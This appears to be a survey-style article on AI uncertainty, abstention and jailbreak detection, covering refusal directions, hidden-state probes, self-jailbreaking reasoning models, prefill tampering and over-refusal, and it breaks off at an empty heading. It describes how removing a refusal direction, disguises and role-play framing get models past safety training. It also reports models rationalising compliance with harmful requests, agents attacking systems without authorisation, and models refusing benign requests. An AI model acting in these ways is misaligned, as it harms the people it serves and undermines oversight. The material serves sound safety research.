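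*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that internal activity in a family of Polish models separated known from unknown names almost perfectly, but the models wrote "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Predicting whether a particular answer will be wrong is harder than recognizing a name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict errors on questions the model did answer, and the best one they tested had an AUROC of 0.732.

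### Missing details and false premises

Some questions have no good direct answer however much a model knows. The largest test of such cases is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, meaning that it should avoid a definitive answer. It may do this by admitting ignorance, asking for a missing detail or correcting a mistaken assumption. The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

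- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal views.
- The context lacks a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For some math and science questions, the researchers made unanswerable versions by deleting the information before the final question. A second language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to recall.

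To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24 percent on average, even on math and science. Letting one of the reasoning models think longer before answering improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on one set of math problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

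The reasoning models often wrote doubts in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't indicate this in their responses.

The reward used in training is the most likely reason that reasoning models abstain less. These models usually learn from problems with checkable answers, where a guess may earn a reward and an abstention does not. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive saved versions of one model and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention, which suggests that reasoning doesn't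 have to make it worse.

Reasoning can help most when the problem is visible in the question. A model that works through a dose calculation will find that it needs a weight, and one that compares a claim with known facts may notice a false premise. o1 did better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on two sets of false-premise questions, but not overall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to explain what is missing after they decline to answer. Reasoning is likely to help less when a model recognizes a name but misremembers a fact about it, because nothing in the question reveals the error.

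Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more often when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) described the situations in which they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But the prompt added no information about any particular question, so the gain suggests that some failures come from a tendency to answer.

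### Knowing more or declining more

Newer models can answer more factual questions correctly, which makes their abstention harder to judge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests recall on difficult factual questions and penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its score runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give 0. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

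The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The table combines spring 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, with hallucination rates from the newsletter karozieminski. The other columns are approximate and are calculated from these two, treating the score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

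| Model | Score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 50% | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the three but had the lowest score because it rarely declined. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra with a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable answered 67 percent of questions correctly. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 24 percent incorrectly and declined about 9 percent. Fable therefore outscored Opus 4.7 by answering more questions correctly, although it declined much less often. A model with only a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, so it must have declined nearly every question it did not answer correctly.

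Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, also find that more capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites AgentAbstain, a set of 263 paired tasks in which an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best of 17 leading models reached 59.5 percent paired accuracy. In its own test, *Calibrated Enough to Know* asked models for short-term predictions of prices, sports results and rain that they could not reliably make. Some models never committed to a prediction and others always did, with no clear relation to capability.

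Some of the newest models decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about satellite images, including 12 that the evidence could not settle, and ran each of those three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs. But on 41 answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5 percent of runs, compared with 8.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they answered, Astra was right 98.0 percent of the time and Sonnet 75.9 percent. Across all runs of these answerable questions, Astra was right in about 41 percent and wrong in about 1 percent, while Sonnet was right in about 69 percent and wrong in about 22 percent.

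Astra usually abstained on recognition questions without viewing an image, which means many of its refusals could not have come from trying and failing to interpret one. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

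## Internal signals that separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests

A model's hidden states can mark a name as unknown even when the model goes on to answer. In chat models, they also usually differ between harmful and harmless requests, often clearly enough for a linear probe to tell the two apart. Disguising a harmful request makes the difference smaller but doesn't always remove it. Researchers disagree about whether the probes detect the harm itself or just the way people phrase the harmful requests in test collections.

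### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states controls whether the model refuses. Researchers usually calculate this refusal direction from the last input token. They can test its effect by steering toward it or by removing it. If r is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, removing it turns a hidden state h into:

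h′ = h − (h · r) r

With r = (1, 0), for example, the hidden state (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). The rest of the hidden state is unchanged, but later layers can no longer get any information from that direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Align in Depth*, later renamed *Bleeding Pathways*, that removing this direction can make a model comply with harmful requests. They attribute this to safety training that teaches only refusal, which makes the model's safety depend on one easily manipulated direction.

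Removing the refusal direction might make a model represent a harmful request as harmless, or it might leave the representation of harm intact and remove only the tendency to refuse. Several later studies took the first view, treating the refusal direction as the model's representation of harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested these two possibilities on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before a message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. By both points, the model has processed the whole request.

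The template tokens contain no information about the request, but they affect refusal. Leaving them out lowered the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2, from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3, and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2.

The researchers then averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They scored other requests by which average they resembled more, using cosine similarity:

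s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, because harm and refusal point in opposite directions there:

| Request | Response | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
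| Harmless | Refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

On average, then, the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse it. The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. These requests were still closer to the harmless group at the first position, so the signal there is probably not just a reaction to vocabulary.

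Steering toward either harmfulness or refusal made the models refuse more, so refusals alone could not show that the two signals were different. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models tended to answer no, as expected, when steered toward refusal, but yes when steered toward harmfulness. This means that steering toward harmfulness changed the model's assessment of the request, while steering toward refusal mostly produced the words of a refusal.

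The researchers also examined three types of jailbreak: strings found by a search program, persuasive rewording, and prewritten templates around the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues call the harm signal the model's "internal belief", a strong term for a direction that influences one yes-or-no answer in three fairly small models.

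### What a disguise hides

Zhao and colleagues compared averages over many requests, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how well a probe classifies individual disguised requests. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and had a language model write a harmless version of each with similar wording and structure. They then applied two kinds of disguise to both versions, one that conceals the wording and one that presents the request as a programming task. Because the harmless requests had the same disguises, a probe could not succeed just by detecting a disguise.

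At each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last token of 10 percent of the prompts and tested it on the other 90 percent. The best probes were nearly perfect on undisguised requests and around 80 percent accurate on disguised ones, with about ten times as many errors. For one of the disguises, the researchers used only attacks that had succeeded, so some of the signal remained even in requests that the model had answered. But they apparently trained and tested the probes on the same disguises, so accuracy on a new kind could be much lower.

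To test whether harm becomes easier to detect as the model writes a harmful answer, the researchers trained separate probes for each token position in the answer. In the original model, the probes became less accurate as the answer went on, even though the first tokens often only restate the task and the harmful details come later.

Another measurement suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The researchers calculated the probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version without safety training assigned to each token of a harmful answer. The first token was the least probable. From the second to the eighth, the safety-trained model assigned the harmful text about the same probability as the other model did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training therefore offers much less protection once an attack gets the model past its first word or two.

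### Traces of jailbreaks shared online

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report a clear separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in eight open models. Three were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Three were instruction-tuned versions, one was an "abliterated" model with its safety behavior removed, and one was Mamba-2, which processes text without attention.

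For each layer, the researchers stacked the hidden states of all prompts into a three-way table X, with one dimension for prompts, one for token positions and one for entries of the hidden state. They approximated the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(n) bᵣ(t) cᵣ(k)

Here, aᵣ(n), bᵣ(t) and cᵣ(k) measure how strongly pattern r appears in prompt n, at token position t and in entry k. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label it as a jailbreak or not. Jailbreaks and other prompts were already well separated in early layers.

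Their smaller preliminary study, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025), gives exact results for two models. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, with recall, the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best scores were 94.5 percent for GPT-J, using 240 prompts, and 94.2 percent for Mamba-2, using 400. The researchers tried 48 combinations of layer, type of internal signal and classifier on each model, so the best scores probably overstate how well the method would do on new prompts. For GPT-J, 38 of the 48 combinations scored below 80 percent.

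The results for base models make it doubtful that the classifiers detect a model's recognition of an attack, because these models had no safety training for a jailbreak to get past. The classifiers may instead detect role-play or instructions to ignore rules, which are common in jailbreaks that people share online. In the 2026 study, the training and test jailbreaks came from the same online collection, and the datasets included no strings found by a search program. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers would detect other types of attack.

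### Changes in uncertainty across a prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal in how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads. They used the logit lens, a technique that passes a hidden state from a middle layer directly to the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. This gives a rough set of probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured the uncertainty at each position t by its entropy:

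Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability that token v comes next. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and high if many tokens seem about equally likely.

Monotonicity, the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in a chosen direction, worked best on two of the three models. Suppose one prompt has entropies of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another has 3, 5, 2 and 4. Both average 3.5, but entropy falls at all three steps in the first and at only one in the second, so their monotonicity scores for falling entropy are 1 and 0.33.

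The method needs no trained classifier, but the researchers had to use data to determine whether falling or rising entropy indicated a harmful prompt in each model. It was falling entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and rising entropy in Gemma-7b. Although the paper is about jailbreaks, its harmful prompts came from collections of harmful requests, and the researchers did not check whether any got past a model's safety training. The table shows the average AUROC at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

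| Model | Compared with ordinary harmless prompts | Compared with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones tended to score higher than the harmful prompts. For Llama and one of the collections of harmful prompts, the AUROC was only 0.090. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed rather than whether it is harmful. They expect fewer problems in ordinary use, where most harmless prompts do not resemble attacks. They leave comparisons with simpler measures, such as prompt length and perplexity, to future work, so it is unclear how much the entropy measure adds to them.

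### Probes that fail on new data

If a probe learns the style of harmful prompts in one collection, it should fail on harmful prompts in a different style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and on one of two harmful collections, and tested them on collections not used in training. The ranges in the table cover all seven models.

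| Harmful training prompts | New harmless prompts passed (Dolly) | New harmful prompts caught (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts caught (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful prompts, most of which were undisguised requests. Larger models did no better. A likely reason for the near-zero results is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca contains instructions. A probe can separate the two datasets by detecting questions, and it will then miss harmful requests phrased as instructions.

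Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to hidden states. On prompts from familiar collections, it was 84 to 100 percent accurate, and usually above 95 percent. A probe's high accuracy on these prompts therefore does not show that it has detected anything beyond wording.

In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded these versions without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, so they reacted to alarming words as well as sentence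 patterns.

### How both sets of results can hold

A hidden state can contain a signal for harm even if a probe trained on it mainly detects something else. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. The first is 4 for questions and 0 for instructions, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The training data consist of harmful questions at (4, 1) and harmless instructions at (0, 0). A probe that uses the difference of means, (4, 1), gives the question entry four times as much weight as the harm entry.

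The training groups score about 4.12 and 0, and a threshold of 2.06, halfway between them, separates them perfectly. But a harmful instruction at (0, 1) scores only 0.24, so the probe misses it, and a harmless question at (4, 0) scores 3.88, so the probe flags it. If the hidden states stay the same but each training group contains equal numbers of questions and instructions, the difference of means becomes (0, 1), and the new probe classifies all four cases correctly.

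*Align in Depth* provides some evidence that real models work this way. It rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so sentence patterns were a poor guide to which requests were harmful. Probes trained on both versions still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were undisguised. The probes may have relied on vocabulary, since the rewriting replaced the harmful words.

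*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) found that probes can work on attacks missing from their training data. The researchers trained the probes on 1,024 plainly worded harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones, then tested them on disguised attacks. Half of the harmless requests came from the same collection as the harmful ones. The models were diffusion language models, which start with an entirely blank answer and fill in many positions at once over several steps, so they have hidden states for the whole answer before they have written any of it. One probe was trained on the prompt's hidden states and another on the answer's.

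The table shows the share of attacks on the model LLaDA-8B that got past the probes and produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | No probe | Prompt probe | Answer probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Request nested in an innocent-looking task | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| Text interleaved with blanks | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

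The prompt probe was very good at detecting attacks produced by automated rewriting but missed most attacks that interleaved text with blanks. The interleaved attacks left a much clearer signal in the blank answer, where the model was already preparing its response. The prompt probe also caused no additional refusals on XSTest, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of its questions. Including harmless prompts from the same collection as the harmful ones may have helped. But the studies also used different models, and Hazimeh and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all prompt tokens instead of using only the last one.

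The probes worked on one diffusion model but largely failed on another, Dream-7B, where 88.9 percent of the nested requests still succeeded with the prompt probe and 87.2 percent with both probes combined. Whether a jailbreak probe generalizes depends on the model, the attack and the training examples, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to show that it does.

### Whether the model uses the signal

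Even a reliable harm probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal states. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing those states. Removing the refusal direction makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which is evidence that the model uses that direction to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment shows that changing the harm signal can alter the model's assessment of a request. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets researchers disable individual neurons to distinguish those that cause a safety failure from those that are merely active during one.

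Such experiments can also be hard to interpret. Kadali and Papalexakis used their classifiers to find layers with a strong jailbreak signal and had the abliterated model skip those layers. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still responded normally to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. But the researchers counted garbled or repetitive text as a stopped jailbreak, so skipping the layers may just have damaged the model's ability to write coherently. The model presumably answered most harmless prompts normally because they triggered little skipping. The researchers caution that a strong signal in a layer does not show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

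Training a model to keep harmful and harmless text further apart in its hidden states may help it act on the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the success rate of the programming disguise fell from 89.8 percent to 0. The model's refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 11.9 percent to 10.1 percent on one test. But the same training pushed the model's hidden states toward those of a safe answer, so the improvement may not have come from better recognition.

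A developer can use the signal in a detector without knowing whether the model uses it. In Hazimeh and colleagues' system, probes score the model's hidden states, and separate software returns a fixed refusal if the combined score is too high. The model is unchanged and would have answered many of the requests that the system blocked.

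## Models that say a request looks like a jailbreak

A language model can also write that a request looks harmful. It may do this when asked to judge the request, when reasoning about safety before answering, or without any prompting. Such a statement makes the model safer only if it changes the answer, and in many experiments it doesn't.

### Judging a request and answering it

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, tested five open models on the same 500 jailbreaks, each a harmful request reworded and nested in an innocent-looking task. In one run, they asked the model whether the request was harmful. In the other, they sent the jailbreak directly and had a GPT model judge whether the response was harmful. They then paired the two results for each request.

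| Model | Judged harmful | Responded safely | Judged harmful, but gave a harmful response | Judged harmless, and gave a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at judging whether requests were harmful, but it gave more harmful responses. If software had refused every request that a model judged harmful, only the failures in the last column would have remained.

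However, all 500 requests in the experiment were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have judged every one correctly. These figures therefore don't show how well the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Asking a model to judge a request may also help cause the recognition that the question is meant to measure. Ding and colleagues deleted words from two types of jailbreak to find the 15 that most affected each model's output. In Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, these included 16 percent of the words in the original harmful request when the model was answering, and 33 percent when it was judging. The judging instruction also moved the models' hidden states back toward those produced by plainly harmful requests. A model that answers a jailbreak may therefore never have judged the request, rather than having ignored its own judgment.

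*SDGO* reports the same figures for Qwen2.5-72B and proposes using a model's own judgments as the reward when training its answers. Other kinds of training can leave a model complying with requests that it judges harmful. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that different kinds of training had made compliant with harmful requests. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen outcomes, still rated these requests as policy violations that deserved refusal, about as strongly as the original models did. In models fine-tuned on example responses, this judgment collapsed. Two models that comply equally often can therefore differ greatly in how well they identify harm.

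### Asking for the judgment first

Ding and colleagues built a defense called SAGE, which needs no training. It places a standard instruction before the user's request, telling the model to do the following:

1. Check the meaning of the request for harmful content, however the user has worded it.
2. Break a nested task into its parts and check whether any of them is harmful.
3. Refuse and explain why if either check finds harm, and otherwise help.

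The model does not have to write out the two checks. Across seven types of jailbreak, SAGE reduced the average attack success rate from 74 to 5 percent on Gemma-2-9B, from 67 to 1 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 57 to 1 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. On two of those types, it reduced the rate for GPT-4o from 85 percent to 0. These were existing attacks, so the results do not show how SAGE would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

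The researchers also tested each half of the instruction on its own against two types of jailbreak. Gemma's attack success rate was 0 with both halves, 84 percent with only the rules for responding, and 87 percent with only the checks. But this measure counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4o also rated how harmful the responses were, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.05 with only the checks, compared with 4.45 for the undefended model, so the checks alone made the responses much less harmful, although the model rarely refused outright.

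SAGE slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o rated the three smaller models' general answers 0.12 to 0.28 points lower on average on a five-point scale, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on math word problems did not change. The tests consisted mostly of ordinary questions, so they are a weak check for over-refusal.

### Whether reasoning makes models more resistant

A reasoning model can judge a request before answering it, without a special instruction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's o1 models became more robust in a few settings when they used more computation to answer.

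Later work found the opposite in many open models. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 undisguised harmful requests. Developers had made these models by training ordinary ones further on subjects such as math and programming. The ordinary models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60 to 95 percent of the time.

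In 20 to 60 percent of these failures, the model had reasoned its way into complying, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. A model might assume that the user was a security professional or writing fiction, although nothing in the request suggested it. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labeling steps in a model's reasoning, calls this "intent rationalization". The models did not simply copy the habit from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the data for one of them, s1.1, and found none of the phrases it often used to excuse compliance.

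In more than 85 percent of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This is stronger evidence than Ding and colleagues' experiment that a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, because nobody asked the model to judge the request. s1.1 could return to refusing when Yong and Bach steered it toward perceiving harm just after it had made an excuse, which suggests that the excuses helped cause the compliance.

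*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes reasoning models' harmful answers to a pattern of reasoning they learn from math and programming. The model restates the problem and then solves it, with no step for deciding whether it should. Both the reasoning models and the ordinary models tested were nearly perfect at detecting harmful requests, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers. Telling them to consider the user's intention first did not fix this. One model wrote that a request was unethical and illegal, then fulfilled it while noting that it did not condone such behavior.

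Several 2026 studies also found little or no benefit from reasoning:

- *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safety rates of 52.0 percent for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 75.6 percent without it. For Pangu-7B, the rates were 75.0 and 99.8 percent.
- *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found that Qwen3 with reasoning still complied with 91.1 percent of harmful requests from AdvBench and 87.9 percent from HarmBench when they were framed as role-play. The study did not compare the two modes under matched conditions, so it shows only that the weakness persists.
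- *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asked Gemini, Claude and GPT models to judge whether prompts were attacks. None had a better F1 score with reasoning, but the researchers allowed only a little of it, with a limit of 1,024 tokens or a low effort setting.

Reasoning can still help when an instruction directs it toward refusal. Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on four types of jailbreak. Attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time without a defense and never with the SAGE instruction. With SAGE, the model consistently identified the harmful content in its reasoning and then refused.

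### Training a model to act on its judgment

In and colleagues tried to build this connection into the model. They trained reasoning models on 1,000 examples, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless. In each example, the chain of thought restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stops or solves the problem. The table shows results for five smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The figures for harmful answers are averages over two sets of plain requests and four types of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

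| Model size (parameters) | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 69.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| 7 billion | 82.2% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| 8 billion | 83.5% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 78.8% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 32 billion | 82.5% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement occurred even without the written judgment. When the researchers removed only that sentence from the training examples, harmful answers still fell to 31.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15.6 percent in the 8-billion one. Including the judgment cut those rates by more than half.

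The balance of examples was just as important. With no harmless examples among the 1,000, these two models refused about 85 percent of the harmless XSTest questions. With 500 harmless examples, they refused at most 2 percent but gave harmful answers about 73 percent of the time. Increasing the total to 3,000 examples eased this tradeoff. Both models then refused 2.4 percent of the harmless questions and gave harmful answers 10.4 and 4.7 percent of the time.

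Even a small amount of such training can have a large effect. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, and the resulting model refused over 95 percent of harmful requests on safety tests. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead steers the first few steps of a model's reasoning, which reduced jailbreak success by up to 57.6 percent in models that take both images and text.

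### The cost to honest users

Over-refusal is much rarer when developers test their own large commercial models, though these tests use different questions. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results, reports that Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.23 percent of benign ones, compared with 0.05 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused more benign requests when it reasoned for longer. The refusals were mostly in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so they mainly affected people with legitimate work in those fields.

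Newer models show the same trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's separate cybersecurity filters, accepting that they would block some benign uses.

### Noticing altered text in the model's own voice

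A person can also manipulate a model by changing what it appears to have said. Some services let users write the beginning of a model's answer, called a prefill, or edit its earlier turns. Attackers use these features to start a model on a harmful answer, and safety testers use them to see whether a model will continue bad behavior.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their output. They wrote 1,527 trivial either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text supporting one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous text had come from someone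 else. They also recorded whether the model resisted the inserted text by moving away from the option that text supported.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that opposed its preference in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the text's position. It never flagged unaltered text. Detection and resistance often did not occur together, as the table shows for Opus 4.5.

| Location of inserted text | Flagged it, but followed it | Did not flag it, but resisted it |
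|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Claude models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Whether the text opposed the model's preference had a much stronger effect on resistance. A model that returns to its usual answer may therefore just be following its preference, without recognizing that anyone changed the conversation.

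The wording of the question also affects detection. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of alterations to its reasoning. Warning models in advance increased detection and resistance, but also made them flag more unaltered text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50 percent chance that they had written the start of its answer, and asked it to look for signs of this. Such a test measures how well a model detects tampering after a warning, which it would not normally receive.

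Models rarely point out unusual input unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations with text from other sources. When asked about the changes, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced turns with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers instead asked 14 models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned that a turn was not theirs, and both did so very rarely.

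Superficial clues can make detection look better than it is. Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the programming transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones. In another test, software had left hidden formatting tags in the altered messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as evidence. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

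### What a flag has to trigger

Flagging a request as a likely jailbreak makes a model's behavior safer if the model gives less help with harmful requests without becoming much less helpful to honest users. A refusal meets the first condition if the model withholds the harmful content, rather than expressing disapproval and then giving full instructions.

In a task with many steps, a model that flags a problem also has to act on that flag in later steps. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined runs in which AI agents attacked computer systems without authorization. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack also contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In some runs, a model stopped planning an attack on one target after such reasoning but later attacked another.

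A clarifying question is most useful when a request could be harmful or harmless depending on the user's purpose. The model gets information from the user instead of inventing an excuse. Asking is safer only if the model withholds the risky part until the user answers and is prepared to refuse if the answer is unsatisfactory. Because the user can lie, a question offers little protection when the information would be dangerous no matter who had it.

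A report to the developer or a human supervisor does not by itself prevent a harmful answer. The report helps if the model also pauses, or if the recipient can act in time to prevent further harm. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate model may mostly report honest users, so a report is a better reason to have a person review the conversation than to punish the user automatically.

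## Attacks spread over many turns or many examples

Per-request recognition judges each message without the conversation or account history around it, so it can judge every message correctly and still miss an attack in which no single message is harmful. A message may only ask the model to expand on its last answer, so its meaning depends on earlier turns. A harmful project may consist of questions that are each ordinary. The harmful material may also appear only in the model's replies, which a filter on user messages does not score.

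### Gradual escalation

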